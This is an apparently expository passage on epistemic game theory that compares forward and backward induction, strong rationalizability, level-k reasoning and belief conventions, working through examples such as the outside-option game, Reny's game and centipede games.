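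Catonini's general proof shows that the speed of elimination can change what players might do after someone leaves a surviving path, but not in a way that makes players leave that path.

The three versions of the conditions on belief revision, described in the previous section, also lead to the same prediction. Battigalli and colleagues show that they leave the same strategies after every round. If a player's beliefs at the histories that one strategy allows follow Bayes' rule whenever it applies, an analyst can always extend them to the rest of the game in a way that satisfies even the stricter version. The extension also preserves strong belief in the strategies that survived each earlier round.

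This can fail if an analyst adds restrictions on what players believe after a surprise. In the example with Isa and Joe, suppose the analyst requires Isa to be certain that Joe's next choice will be "right" if Isa goes left and Joe continues. Rényi's conditions then require Isa to believe the same after going right. The looser version does not, so it allows a strategy that Rényi's version rules out. Restrictions on initial beliefs alone don't cause this problem.

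### When reasoning stops early

People may reason for only a few rounds. In the outside-option game, Out survives two rounds of elimination but not three. If an analyst knows that the players' type structure is complete, the analyst can conclude that a player 1 who takes Out has reasoned for at most two rounds. Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2021) show in *The implications of finite-order reasoning* that this conclusion is not justified without that knowledge.

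For example, everyone may assume that player 2 is tough and always plays R. Any rational player 1 then takes Out, however many rounds of reasoning player 1 does. As in a structure without the confident type, player 2 can plan R without violating strong belief. An observer who sees only Out can't tell whether player 1 has reasoned very little or without limit under this shared assumption.

Brandenburger and colleagues therefore ask which strategies are consistent with m rounds of reasoning in at least one type structure. For typical games, they answer this using sequences of strategy sets in which strong belief in the earlier sets justifies each later set. These sets can include strategies that m rounds of strong rationalizability remove.

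In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When two people play it three times, the first round of strong rationalizability requires them to defect in the last period, the second round in the middle period, and the third round in the first period. But a player who cooperates in the middle period may still have reasoned for two or more rounds. In some type structures, the opponent's first move may have convinced the player that the opponent is irrational, so the player may hope that cooperation will be rewarded.

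An experimenter learns more by asking for a choice in every possible situation. If someone chooses to cooperate in the middle period whatever happened in the first, they either are not rational or do not strongly believe that the opponent is rational. This is because at least one first move must fit what they expected from a rational opponent, and a rational opponent will defect in the last period anyway.

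Level-k thinking is another model of limited reasoning that experimenters often use. It starts with a fixed guess about how people play, commonly that every choice is equally likely. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to this guess, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to level 1, and so on. Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, adapt this to sequential games by adding the best-rationalization principle. At each decision point, a level-k player assumes the opponent has the highest level below k that could have led there. If no level below k could have led there, the player goes back to the original guess.

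Schipper and Zhou show that their model's predictions are not always a subset or a superset of those from k rounds of strong rationalizability. The outside-option game shows how much the two can differ. If player 1 guesses that L and R are equally likely, entering and playing T has an expected payoff of 1.5, so a level-1 player 1 takes Out. If player 2 guesses that T and B are equally likely after entry, R has an expected payoff of 1.5 and L only 0.5, so a level-1 player 2 plans to play R.

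A level-2 player 1 expects R and also takes Out. A level-2 player 2 cannot explain entry, because a level-1 player 1 would not enter, so player 2 returns to the original guess and plans R. The same thing happens at every higher level, so the prediction is always Out. The best-rationalization principle has no effect, because this starting guess never gives player 1 a reason to enter. Strong rationalizability allows player 1 to hold any belief about player 2's choice, including confidence in L, which explains entry.

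### Removing weakly dominated strategies

A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Repeatedly removing such strategies from the payoff table often gives the same result as strong rationalizability. In the outside-option game, this procedure first removes the strategy of entering and playing B, then R, then Out.

Removing weakly dominated strategies in a different order can change the prediction, even for the path of play. Bicchieri and Schulte defend the standard solution, which is to remove all players' weakly dominated strategies in each round. They prove that in finite games where players remember what they have seen and done, this procedure leaves the same strategies as a corresponding elimination on the game tree. Battigalli and Siniscalchi report that it is equivalent to strong rationalizability in a large class of games.

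The two methods rest on different assumptions about beliefs. Bicchieri and Schulte justify removing weakly dominated strategies by assuming that players initially assign positive probability to every opposing strategy, so no move is a complete surprise. Under strong rationalizability, player 2 can initially be certain that player 1 will choose Out, and the method then determines what player 2 must believe if player 1 enters.

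## Forward and backward induction: the same path, different beliefs

In 1997, Pierpaolo Battigalli proved that backward induction and strong rationalizability predict the same path of play in a large class of games, even though only strong rationalizability has players draw conclusions from how play reached a decision. Perea (2018), in *Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome*, calls this a "remarkable result". The two methods can still predict different choices after an unexpected move, and when players move simultaneously, they can also predict different paths.

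### Battigalli's theorem

The theorem applies to finite games with perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The games must also have no relevant ties, which means that for any two end points, the player who moves where the paths to them separate is not indifferent between the two. Without such ties, backward induction picks exactly one move at every point of the game, and therefore one path. Battigalli showed that any combination of strategies that survives strong rationalizability follows that path.

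Because strong rationalizability matches common strong belief in rationality, the theorem has a version about beliefs. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that, for any given game, players in a complete type structure follow the backward-induction path if they satisfy a large enough finite number of the conditions R¹, R², R³ and so on. In *The Logic of Backward Induction*, Arieli and Aumann (2013) later gave a simpler formulation and proof, using a rationality condition they consider more compelling than utility maximization.

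Asheim (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, notes that the theorem holds even if players move more than once. This is the difficult case because a player who has done something unexpected may move again, and the first move could be evidence about the second. However, the theorem requires unrestricted beliefs, since a shared convention about how people play can lead to a different path.

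### Two games with four moves

Reny's game, from the section on strong belief, differs from a short centipede game only in its payoffs. In both games, the players take turns to stop or continue. The table lists player 1's payoffs first.

| How the game ends | Reny's game | Centipede |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at the first move | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Player 2 stops at the second move | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
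| Player 1 stops at the third move | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Player 2 stops at the fourth move | 0, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Nobody stops | 4, 0 | 5, 3 |

In both games, backward induction predicts that player 1 stops at the first move. Player 2 would stop at the fourth move to get 3 instead of 0 in Reny's game, or 4 instead of 3 in the centipede. Player 1 would therefore stop at the third move, so player 2 would stop at the second.

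Suppose player 1 unexpectedly continues at the first move of Reny's game. Under backward induction, player 2 still expects player 1 to stop at the third move. Player 2 would get only 1 by continuing, so player 2 stops and gets 2.

Under forward induction, player 2 concludes that player 1 gave up a sure 3 in the hope of getting 4 at the end. This is rational only if player 1 believed player 2 would continue twice with a probability of at least 2/3. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to continue again, and continues too, planning to stop at the fourth move.

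The disagreement is about q, the probability that player 1 will continue at the third move. It is 0 under backward induction and 1 under forward induction. Continuing once and then stopping is worth 3q + (1 − q) to player 2, which is more than the 2 from stopping now if q is above 1/2.

Under each method, player 2 keeps one belief about player 1 and gives up another. With forward induction, player 2 still thinks player 1 is rational, but concludes that player 1 expected player 2 to choose 0 over 3. With backward induction, player 2 still thinks player 1 expects sensible play at the fourth move, but cannot explain the first move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that expecting backward-induction play after a surprising move can be inconsistent with the best-rationalization principle, as it is here.

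Player 1 still stops immediately, because continuing yields a payoff of only 1 against the first reply and at most 2 against the second.

In the centipede, the two methods agree about player 2's reply as well. Stopping immediately pays player 1 only 1, so it makes sense to continue and then stop at the third move for 3 if player 1 thinks player 2 will continue with a probability above 1/3. Player 2 can explain the surprise without supposing that player 1 expected an irrational choice. Strong rationalizability takes four rounds:

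1. Player 2 drops the plan to continue twice, because stopping at the fourth move pays 4 instead of 3.
2. Player 1 drops the plan to continue twice. Player 2 would stop at the fourth move, leaving player 1 with 2 instead of the 3 from stopping at the third.
3. If player 1 continues, player 2 now has to expect player 1 to stop at the third move. Player 2 drops the plan to continue and then stop, since continuing would pay 1 and stopping pays 2.
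4. Player 1 expects player 2 to stop at the second move, so continuing would pay 0. Player 1 drops the plan to continue and then stop.

These are the steps of backward induction, in the same order. If player 1 continues anyway, the most sophisticated plan that explains this is to continue and then stop, which survived three rounds. Player 2 then expects player 1 to stop at the next turn, so player 2 stops first.

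Strong belief affects the path in this game. If the players were certain of each other's rationality only at the start, player 2 could take an unexpected first move as proof that player 1 is irrational and will continue again. Player 2 would then plan to continue, and player 1 could foresee this, rationally continue, and collect 3 at the third move.

### Why the paths coincide

Heifetz and Perea (2015) give a direct proof of Battigalli's theorem in *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability*. Perea (2018) and Catonini instead use the fact that the order of elimination does not affect the predicted paths, so they only need to show that backward induction is one possible order. The table lists the plans that the players drop at each step under two elimination orders for Reny's game.

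| Step | Backward order | Usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2: continue twice | Player 2: continue twice; player 1: continue, then stop |
| 2 | Player 1: continue twice | Player 1: continue twice; player 2: stop at the second move |
| 3 | Player 2: continue, then stop | |
| 4 | Player 1: continue, then stop | |

In the backward order, player 1's plan to continue and then stop survives until the end, although its payoff is always lower than that of stopping immediately. At step 3, it is the only remaining plan that can explain player 1 unexpectedly continuing, so player 2 plans to stop. In the usual order, player 2 plans to continue instead, but both orders end with player 1 stopping at the first move.

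Catonini's argument also covers games with simultaneous moves, where backward reasoning may leave several paths. It treats backward reasoning as an incomplete order of elimination. (Backward reasoning also restricts moves at points that the remaining strategies can no longer reach, but those restrictions have no effect on the path.) Removing any strategies that still fail the test of strong rationalizability completes the order. The completed order leaves the same paths as the usual one, and completing it can only remove paths. So backward reasoning allows every path that strong rationalizability allows.

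Battigalli's theorem follows. With perfect information and no relevant ties, backward induction allows only one path. Strong rationalizability always leaves at least one path, so it must leave exactly that one.

### Believing only in future rationality

Perea (2014), in *Belief in the opponentsʼ future rationality*, turns the backward-induction view of surprises into an explicit theory of belief. At every point of the game, a player believes that opponents will choose rationally from then on, including in any choice they are making at that moment. The player also believes that opponents always believe this about others, and so on. Perea calls this common belief in future rationality. It does not require a player to think that past moves were rational, so the player need not infer anything from them about what opponents will do next.

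In Reny's game, a player 2 who reasons this way expects player 1 to choose rationally at the third move and to expect a rational choice at the fourth. Player 2 therefore stops, whatever the reason for player 1's first move. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea, 2010), an earlier comparison of the two theories, reports that in games with perfect information and no ties, common belief in future rationality leads to the backward-induction strategies, including the moves off the path.

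The same article compares elimination procedures for the two theories. Both keep a list of possible strategies for each point of the game. If a strategy is strictly dominated at some point, meaning that another strategy or a random mixture of strategies always does better there, the backward procedure removes it from the lists at that point and all earlier ones. The forward-induction procedure, by Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson, also removes it from the lists at later points. In the outside-option game, entering and playing B is always worse than Out at the first move. The backward procedure therefore removes this plan from the list at the start but not from the list after entry, so player 2 can still expect B. Shimoji and Watson's procedure removes it from both, so player 2 can expect only T.

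A player who holds common belief in future rationality always believes that opponents hold it too, even after an unexpected move. Forward induction lacks this consistency. Under it, player 2 in Reny's game has to conclude after the first move that player 1 doesn't believe in player 2's rationality, and so doesn't reason as player 2 does. Common strong belief in rationality therefore needs a type structure that includes unsophisticated opponents, while a small finite structure is enough for common belief in future rationality.

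### When players move simultaneously

*Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (Catonini and Penta, 2026) extends backward reasoning to games with simultaneous moves and private information, building on earlier work by Penta. Its method, backward rationalizability, repeatedly removes strategies that are not best replies to any belief still allowed. At each point in the game, a player must expect opponents to continue as some remaining strategy prescribes, but that strategy need not be one that would have led there. Player 2 can therefore believe that player 1 meant to take Out, entered by accident, and will now follow the rest of the original strategy.

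An analyst can find the same predictions by working backwards. The analyst first applies ordinary rationalizability to each final part of the game as if it stood alone, then moves back to the previous decision, keeps only strategies consistent with those results, and applies rationalizability again.

The final part of the outside-option game is the battle of the sexes, where all four choices survive. At the first move, player 1 drops the plan to enter and play B, which yields at most 1. Player 1 may still take Out, expecting R, or enter and play T, expecting L. Player 2 may still plan either L or R.

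This leaves three possible paths: Out, entry followed by (T, L), and entry followed by (T, R). The last gives both players 0. It can happen because, unlike in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players need not predict each other correctly. Forward induction keeps only entry followed by (T, L).

Perea conjectured in 2010 that forward induction never allows a path that backward reasoning rules out, but could not find a proof. Catonini's argument about unfinished orders proves the conjecture for finite games without private information in which players observe all past moves. Forward induction can still rule out some backward-rationalizable paths in these games, as it does in the outside-option game.

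Forward induction doesn't always favour entry. In a game that Catonini and Penta take from Perea's 2014 article, player 1 can take Out, with payoffs of 4 and 0, or enter this simultaneous game:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 3 | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| M | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
| D | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 6, 0 |

Player 2 never has a reason to choose Z, and without Z, player 1 has no reason to choose D. The remaining choices form a cycle: U is best against Y, X is best against U, M is best against X, and Y is best against M. So backward reasoning can't eliminate any of these four. Player 1 may therefore enter and play U in the hope of getting 5, or take Out.

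Under forward induction, player 2 infers from entry that player 1 hopes for more than 4, which rules out M. D makes sense only if player 1 expects the irrational Z, so the most sophisticated explanation of entry is that player 1 plans to play U. Player 2's best reply to U is X, which leaves player 1 with 2, so player 1 takes Out. As in the outside-option game, player 2 can infer player 1's next choice from entry, but here that inference deters player 1 from entering.

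Forward and backward induction can allow different strategies even when they predict the same path. Perea's 2010 article gives an example in which player 1's payoff from staying out is so high that no rational plan includes entering. Forward induction then places no condition on what player 2 believes after entry, so it allows two replies. Backward induction allows only one, because player 2 must still expect rational play from that point on.

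### Private information

Backward reasoning is harder to apply when players have private information, because a player's best choice at a given point in the game may depend on which types of opponent would have reached it. Backward rationalizability avoids this problem by letting players draw any conclusion, or none, about an opponent's private information after an unexpected move.

The working-paper version of Catonini and Penta (2024) illustrates this with Ann and Bob, who each own an indivisible good worth 1 or 2 and know only the value of their own. Ann chooses between barter and joint production. Under barter, both decide simultaneously whether to commit, at a small cost, to an exchange that takes place only if both commit. Production pays Ann three-quarters of the combined value of the goods, minus a cost γ between 1/4 and 1/2.

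In backward induction, someone whose good is worth 2 never commits to an exchange, because the other good can't be worth more. Someone whose good is worth 1 could then only get another good worth 1, and doesn't commit either. Ann therefore knows that she will keep her own good if she chooses barter. If her good is worth 1, she chooses production, which gives her at least 1.5 − γ, and this is more than 1. If her good is worth 2, production gives her 3 − γ when Bob's good is also worth 2, but only 2.25 − γ, which is less than 2, when his is worth 1. She may then choose either barter or production, depending on what she believes about Bob.

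With forward induction, if Ann chose barter, Bob would infer that her good is worth 2. Backward rationalizability also allows him to think that it is worth 1 and that she chose barter by mistake. The difference has no effect in this game, since Bob wouldn't exchange in either case. But backward rationalizability lets the analyst solve the barter stage without first working out which owners would choose barter.

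Catonini and Penta also show that a strategy is backward rationalizable exactly when it can occur in an "interim perfect equilibrium" for some specification of the players' initial beliefs about each other. This concept extends subgame-perfect equilibrium to games with private information and lets players form any belief about an opponent's information after a surprise.

### Evidence of a plan, or a mistake?

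The best argument for forward induction is that it uses information that backward reasoning discards. Schipper and Zhou raise this point about versions of level-k thinking that start afresh at every point of the game. In such models, players can keep beliefs about an opponent that the opponent's earlier moves have contradicted. Explaining unexpected moves as mistakes also becomes less convincing as the moves accumulate. In a centipede game with a hundred moves, an opponent who has continued twenty times has probably not slipped twenty times, so it seems unwise to assume that the opponent will stop at the next opportunity.

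Another difficulty for common belief in future rationality is that its predictions can depend on the timing of moves. Perea's 2010 article describes two players who choose without seeing each other's choice. One of player 1's options, c, is never rational, and player 2 should choose e only if c is likely. If they choose simultaneously, player 2 must expect player 1 to choose rationally, so player 2 cannot choose e. If player 1 chooses first, player 2 may believe that player 1 has already chosen c by mistake, so player 2 can choose e. Player 2 has the same information in both cases, and forward induction gives the same answer in both.

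Forward induction has a corresponding weakness when players learn about earlier moves. Suppose that player 2 thinks Reny's game begins at the second move. Forward and backward induction then both predict that player 2 stops, because player 1 would stop at the next move. If player 2 now learns that player 1 has already turned down a payoff of 3, forward induction instead predicts that player 2 continues. Meier and Perea (2024), in *Forward Induction in a Backward Inductive Manner*, argue that news of earlier moves should refine a player's reasoning without completely overturning it. They call this principle supergame monotonicity, and strong rationalizability violates it.

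Catonini and Penta describe backward rationalizability as "agnostic" because it allows a player to treat an opponent's unexpected move as either a mistake or a deliberate choice. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter, because players keep the same expectations about an opponent's future moves however often the opponent departs from them. Catonini and Penta attribute this persistence to the assumption of equilibrium rather than to backward reasoning itself. In *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, Becerril-Borja and Perea propose an intermediate theory in which players believe that opponents will choose rationally in the future and have chosen rationally in a restricted sense in the past.

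The purposeful reading should be more convincing when the belief it requires of player 1 is more plausible. In the outside-option game, player 1 has to believe that L has a probability above 2/3, and L is a sensible choice for a player 2 who expects T. In Reny's game, player 1 has to assign a probability of at least 2/3 to a plan that no rational player 2 would carry out. A slip at the first move seems at least as likely as player 1 holding that belief. Strong belief treats the two cases alike, because it gives any rational explanation, however far-fetched, priority over a mistake.

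Meier and Perea propose applying strong rationalizability first to the last period, then to the last two periods while keeping the restrictions already found, and so on back to the start. In Reny's game, the later periods already determine that player 2 should stop, and learning about player 1's first move can't change this. In the outside-option game, the battle of the sexes leaves both L and R open, so entry can still lead player 2 to choose L. Meier and Perea prove that their method always predicts the same paths as strong rationalizability, although the strategies may differ.

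## How shared conventions about beliefs change the prediction

Battigalli's theorem assumes that players may hold any belief about each other. People who share a history or a set of customs usually take some beliefs for granted and never consider others. As a result, they sometimes cannot explain a move that a stranger could explain easily.

Battigalli and Friedenberg (2009), in *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning*, give an example from driving. Everyone takes it for granted that people expect each other to drive on the right, and that nobody wants an accident. Ann then sees Bob driving on the left. This would make sense if Bob expected Ann to drive on the left too, but Ann is certain that he doesn't. She has to conclude that Bob is irrational, so she can no longer predict what he will do next by assuming he is rational.

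Battigalli and Friedenberg call a fact about beliefs "transparent" if it is true, all players are certain of it at every point of the game, all are certain that the others are certain of it, and so on. Players stay certain of a transparent convention even after a move that makes them stop believing an opponent is rational.

### A convention that brings back Out

Battigalli and Friedenberg study a "lady's choice convention" in their version of the outside-option game. Everyone thinks that the woman, who moves only if the man enters, will try for her best payoff. In this report's version, player 2's best payoff is 3, from (B, R), so the convention is that player 1 expects R and everyone takes this for granted. Player 2 can still choose L or R and believe anything about player 1's strategy.

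A belief restriction, written Δ, specifies which conditional belief systems about the opponent's strategies each player may hold. These are first-order beliefs, as distinct from beliefs about beliefs. Under the convention, Δ requires player 1 to be certain of R and lets player 2 hold any belief.

Δ-rationalizability applies the same test as strong rationalizability in each round, but with only the beliefs in Δ.

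| After round | Player 1 has left | Player 2 has left | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Out; enter and T; enter and B | L; R | |
| 1 | Out | L; R | Against R, Out pays 2, entering and playing B pays 1, and entering and playing T pays 0 |
| 2 | Out | L; R | No surviving strategy leads to entry, so player 2 may believe anything after it |

Every later round repeats round 2, so Out is never eliminated. Without the convention, it was eliminated in round 3. Restricting the players' beliefs therefore restores an outcome that forward induction excludes when they may believe anything.

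The prediction changes because strong belief is non-monotonic. The convention rules out the confident type of player 1, so entering contradicts player 1's rationality, and player 2 may then expect B and plan to play R.

The result depends on which belief player 2 gives up after the surprise. Under transparency, player 2 can't conclude that player 1 had never heard of the convention or didn't trust it, though that might seem more natural. The analysis therefore suits customs that people can hardly imagine anyone doubting, such as which side of the road to drive on, better than a vague expectation about who usually gives way.

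Out also survives if Δ requires only that player 1 give L a probability below 2/3, rather than be certain of R, because Out is then still better than entering. Suppose instead that Δ is looser and lets player 1 give L any probability up to 0.9. If player 1 gives L a probability of 0.9, entering and playing T can be rational, so player 2 has to reply with L. In the next round, player 1 would have to be certain of L, which Δ forbids, so no strategy of player 1 survives. This empty result means that the players cannot satisfy the restriction and also apply forward induction in every round.

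The same happens if the shared convention is only that player 2 would expect B after entry, while player 1 may believe anything. Entering and playing T is rational for a player 1 who expects L, so strong belief requires player 2 to expect T, but the convention requires B. A convention can support Out only if it restricts what player 1 expects.

Δ-rationalizability applies its restriction on beliefs in every round, whereas higher-level players in Schipper and Zhou's level-k model can drop their starting guess. If both players in the outside-option game must always think the other's two choices after entry are equally likely, player 2 would choose R in the first round. Player 1 would then have to be certain of R, which the restriction forbids, so Δ-rationalizability eliminates every strategy. The level-k model predicts Out from the same starting guess.

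Some restrictions cannot bring back a path in this way. *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning* (2026) proves that restricting only players' initial beliefs about each other's private information makes the predicted paths more precise.

### Extensive-form best response sets

An analyst who knows the convention can use Δ-rationalizability. Battigalli and Friedenberg introduced extensive-form best response sets for analysts who don't know the convention and want to find every prediction that some convention could produce.

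Such a set consists of some strategies for player 1, called Q₁, and some for player 2, called Q₂. For each strategy in Q₁, there must be a conditional belief system for player 1 that meets three conditions:

1. The strategy is a best reply to these beliefs at every history the strategy allows.
2. With these beliefs, player 1 strongly believes that player 2 is using a strategy in Q₂.
3. Any other strategy that is a best reply to the same beliefs, in the sense of condition 1, is also in Q₁.

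The same must hold for each strategy in Q₂, with the roles reversed. Condition 3 is called maximality.

The outside-option game has three such sets, not counting the empty one.

| Player 1's strategies | Player 2's strategies | Beliefs that produce the set |
|---|---|---|
| Enter and T | L | All beliefs are possible |
| Out | L; R | Player 1 expects R |
| Out | R | Player 1 expects R, and player 2 would expect B after entry |

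No other combination works. If Q₁ contains entering and playing T, player 2 must be certain of T after entry, so Q₂ contains only L. Player 1 is then certain of L, so Q₁ cannot contain Out. If Q₁ contains only Out, Q₂ must contain R, because player 1 would enter if certain of L.

Forward induction combined with some convention allows both Out and entry followed by (T, L), the two subgame-perfect equilibrium paths. Under every convention, it excludes entry followed by (T, R), which backward rationalizability allows, because if player 1 enters, player 2 understands why.

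### Why maximality is needed

Conditions 1 and 2 look sufficient, since they require each strategy to be rational for a player who strongly believes in the opponent's part of the set. Battigalli and Friedenberg use another game to show that they are not. Player 1 can take Out for a payoff of 2 or enter this simultaneous game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
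| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The set in which player 1 takes Out and player 2 plays left or centre satisfies conditions 1 and 2. If player 1 thinks left and centre are equally likely, Out is a best reply, since up and middle have the same expected payoff as Out, 2. Player 2 can be certain at first that player 1 will take Out and, if player 1 enters instead, assign probability 1/4 to up, 1/4 to middle and 1/2 to down. Left and centre then each give player 2 an expected payoff of 1/2.

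But no type structure can produce this set. Player 2 never has a reason to play right, so player 1 must expect left or centre. A player 1 who thought one more likely than the other would enter. A type of player 1 can therefore rationally take Out only if it considers left and centre equally likely, and then entering and playing up or middle is also rational.

Entry therefore does not contradict player 1's rationality, and player 2 has to explain it. Down always gives player 1 zero, so player 2 must expect up or middle and reply with centre. Player 1 then expects centre, enters and plays middle for 4. If Q₁ includes Out because of those beliefs, maximality requires it to include up and middle too, which reveals the problem. The only nonempty set that meets all three conditions is the one with middle and centre.

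### Every type structure, and no more

Battigalli and Friedenberg prove that forward induction can yield exactly these sets. In any type structure, the strategies consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality form an extensive-form best response set, which may be empty. Conversely, every nonempty set of this kind is exactly the set of strategies consistent with these assumptions in some type structure.

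For the first half of the theorem, take a type and strategy of player 1 that satisfy R¹, R² and all the later conditions. The strategy is a best reply to the type's beliefs, as condition 1 requires. The type strongly believes that player 2 satisfies each condition on the list, and therefore strongly believes that player 2 satisfies all of them together, which gives condition 2. Maximality holds because any other best reply to the same beliefs is just as rational for this type, and changing the strategy does not change its beliefs.

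For the other half, Battigalli and Friedenberg build a small type structure with one type for each strategy in the set. Each type holds the beliefs that justify its strategy and believes that an opponent who uses a strategy in the set has the type built for that strategy. Because of maximality, the strategies that are rational for some type are exactly those in the set. Each type therefore strongly believes that the opponent is rational, and the same argument works for every further condition.

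Strong rationalizability produces one of these sets, so every finite game has at least one that is not empty. An analyst who thinks the players consider every belief possible should use the set that strong rationalizability produces, while an analyst who knows nothing about the context should consider all the sets.

Battigalli and Friedenberg also prove that Δ-rationalizability yields the same sets. For any restriction Δ on beliefs, the surviving strategies form an extensive-form best response set. An analyst can obtain any nonempty set of this kind by letting Δ contain one justifying belief for each strategy in it. The first round then removes every strategy outside the set, and later rounds remove nothing.

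Searching for the sets directly is often easier, since a finite game has finitely many sets of strategies but infinitely many restrictions on beliefs. Checking a set still requires searching infinitely many beliefs for suitable ones. In simultaneous games, an analyst can instead test for dominated strategies. Battigalli and Friedenberg did not know of such a test for sequential games, because maximality depends on which strategies are best replies to the same beliefs.

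The equivalence also depends on defining Δ-rationalizability carefully. A 2003 procedure by Battigalli and Siniscalchi required players to strongly believe only in the latest survivors. *Transparent Restrictions on Beliefs and Forward-Induction Reasoning in Games with Asymmetric Information* (Battigalli and Prestipino, 2013) shows that this is enough if Δ is "closed under compositions", which roughly means that players may combine parts of different allowed beliefs. Otherwise the simpler procedure can give the wrong answer.

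A similar finding holds for the removal of weakly dominated strategies. In *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023), Catonini and De Vito assume players are rational and cautious, and show that the possible results across all type structures are the "self-admissible sets". These sets have a weaker maximality condition than extensive-form best response sets but forbid weakly dominated strategies, so the two theories can disagree. In the game with up, middle and down, Out with left or centre is a self-admissible set but not an extensive-form best response set.

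### Conventions about beliefs about beliefs

The convention that player 1 expects R directly restricts a first-order belief. Other conventions restrict only what players think about each other's beliefs. In those cases, an analyst who lists the first-order beliefs that remain possible and runs Δ-rationalizability with them can get the wrong prediction.

Battigalli and Friedenberg show this with a money-burning game. Their argument also works in the version in the elimination procedure section, where player 1 can burn 1 unit before the battle of the sexes. Suppose the convention is that, if player 1 keeps the unit, player 2 thinks player 1 was certain from the start that player 2 would respond to this with R. If player 1 burns the unit, player 2 may think anything about what player 1 expected.

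This convention allows every first-order belief. Player 1 may believe anything about player 2's replies. Player 2 may even believe that player 1 will keep the unit and play T, but must then regard player 1 as irrational, since T is a bad reply to R. An analyst who looked only at first-order beliefs would find no restriction, run ordinary strong rationalizability, and predict that player 1 keeps the unit and that (T, L) follows.

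In the type structure with the convention, forward induction leads elsewhere:

1. A rational player 1 never burns the unit and plays B.
2. If player 1 keeps the unit, player 2 tries to see this as rational. Player 2 is certain that player 1 expected R, so player 2 expects B and replies with R. If player 1 burns the unit, player 2 expects T and replies with L.
3. Player 1 anticipates both replies. Burning and playing T pays 2, while keeping the unit pays at most 1, so player 1 burns it.

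The two predictions have no strategy in common for either player. They first differ at the second step, where keeping the unit and playing T can be rational for some type of player 1, but not for a type whose expectations match what player 2 believes about them.

The theorem still holds, because some restriction on first-order beliefs gives the correct answer. For example, Δ could require player 1 to expect R after keeping the unit and L after burning it, and player 2 to expect B and T respectively. But an analyst must already know the result of the reasoning to choose this restriction. Running Δ-rationalizability with all the first-order beliefs in a type structure is reliable when the only convention is a restriction on those beliefs that everyone takes for granted.

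### Which paths a convention can support

Conventions have less influence in games with perfect information. Battigalli and Friedenberg prove that in such games, every extensive-form best response set leads to the outcome of a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, as long as any change of strategy that leaves a player's own payoff the same also leaves the other player's payoff the same. Games with no relevant ties meet this condition, and so do zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

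Under this condition, all combinations of strategies in the set give the same payoffs, so players who strongly believe in the set predict the result correctly as long as nobody deviates. If they are also rational, none of them can expect to gain by leaving the path, so the result is a Nash outcome. Their strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium, because the players may still disagree about what would happen off the path.

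This argument can fail when payoffs are tied. Suppose player 1 can take Out, with payoffs of 1 and 1, or let player 2 choose between (0, 0) and (3, 0). Player 2 is indifferent, so either choice is rational. Player 1 may let player 2 choose, hoping for 3, and end up with (0, 0), which is not a Nash outcome.

The Nash outcome need not be the one that backward induction selects. Battigalli and Friedenberg show this with a game in which the players' interests coincide completely:

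| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at the first move | 2 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops at the second move | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 stops at the third move | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

Backward induction and unrestricted forward induction both predict that nobody stops. But suppose everyone assumes that player 1 expects player 2 to stop. Player 1 would then expect to get 1 by continuing, so a rational player 1 stops immediately and gets 2. If player 1 continues anyway, player 2 has to conclude that player 1 is irrational, and may fear another irrational choice at the third move. Player 2 will stop if the probability of that choice is above 2/3, because continuing is then worth less than 1.

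Both players get 2 in two of the extensive-form best response sets. In one of these, player 2 always plans to stop, and in the other, player 2 may plan either to stop or to continue. Only the remaining set leads to payoffs of 3.

In this example, both players want the same outcome, and the most obvious reason for player 1 to continue is to reach it. But because the convention is transparent, player 2 cannot doubt it and instead takes the move as a sign that player 1 may soon choose 0 over 3. Perea's common belief in future rationality rules this out, since it requires player 2 to expect a rational choice at the third move whatever player 1 did before. Forward induction with a convention can therefore be more permissive than backward induction, even on the path of play.

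Shared conventions can't produce every Nash outcome. They can't restore the empty threat in Selten's game from the first section, because no belief makes it rational for player 2 to choose a payoff of 0 over a payoff of 1. Battigalli and Friedenberg prove that in a perfect-information game with no relevant ties, a Nash equilibrium without randomization belongs to some extensive-form best response set if each of its strategies is rational for some belief system.

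Suppose player 1 can stop for payoffs of (2, 2), then player 2 can also stop for (2, 2), then player 1 can stop for (0, 0), and finally player 2 chooses between (4, 4) and (6, 1). Both players stopping at their first opportunity is a Nash equilibrium. But whenever stopping is a best reply for player 1, continuing twice is also a best reply, since it yields at least 2. Under maximality, the stronger condition on ties, player 2 can therefore always explain why player 1 continued, and expects player 1 to continue again. Player 2 then continues in order to get 4 instead of 2, so no convention can support stopping.

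In other games, every convention leads to the same path. Battigalli and Friedenberg examine a three-move centipede game. Player 1 can stop for (2, 1), then player 2 can stop for (1, 4), and then player 1 chooses between (4, 3) and (3, 6). A rational player 1 who continues at the first move chooses (4, 3) at the third. If a set included this plan, player 2 would have to expect it after seeing player 1 continue, and would stop for 4 rather than accept 3. Player 1 would then expect only 1 from continuing, compared with 2 from stopping, so the plan can't belong to the set and player 1 stops at the first move. Longer centipede games also end there.

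Initial belief in rationality would not be enough for this result. Ben-Porath obtained Nash outcomes from that belief only by adding a "grain of truth" assumption.

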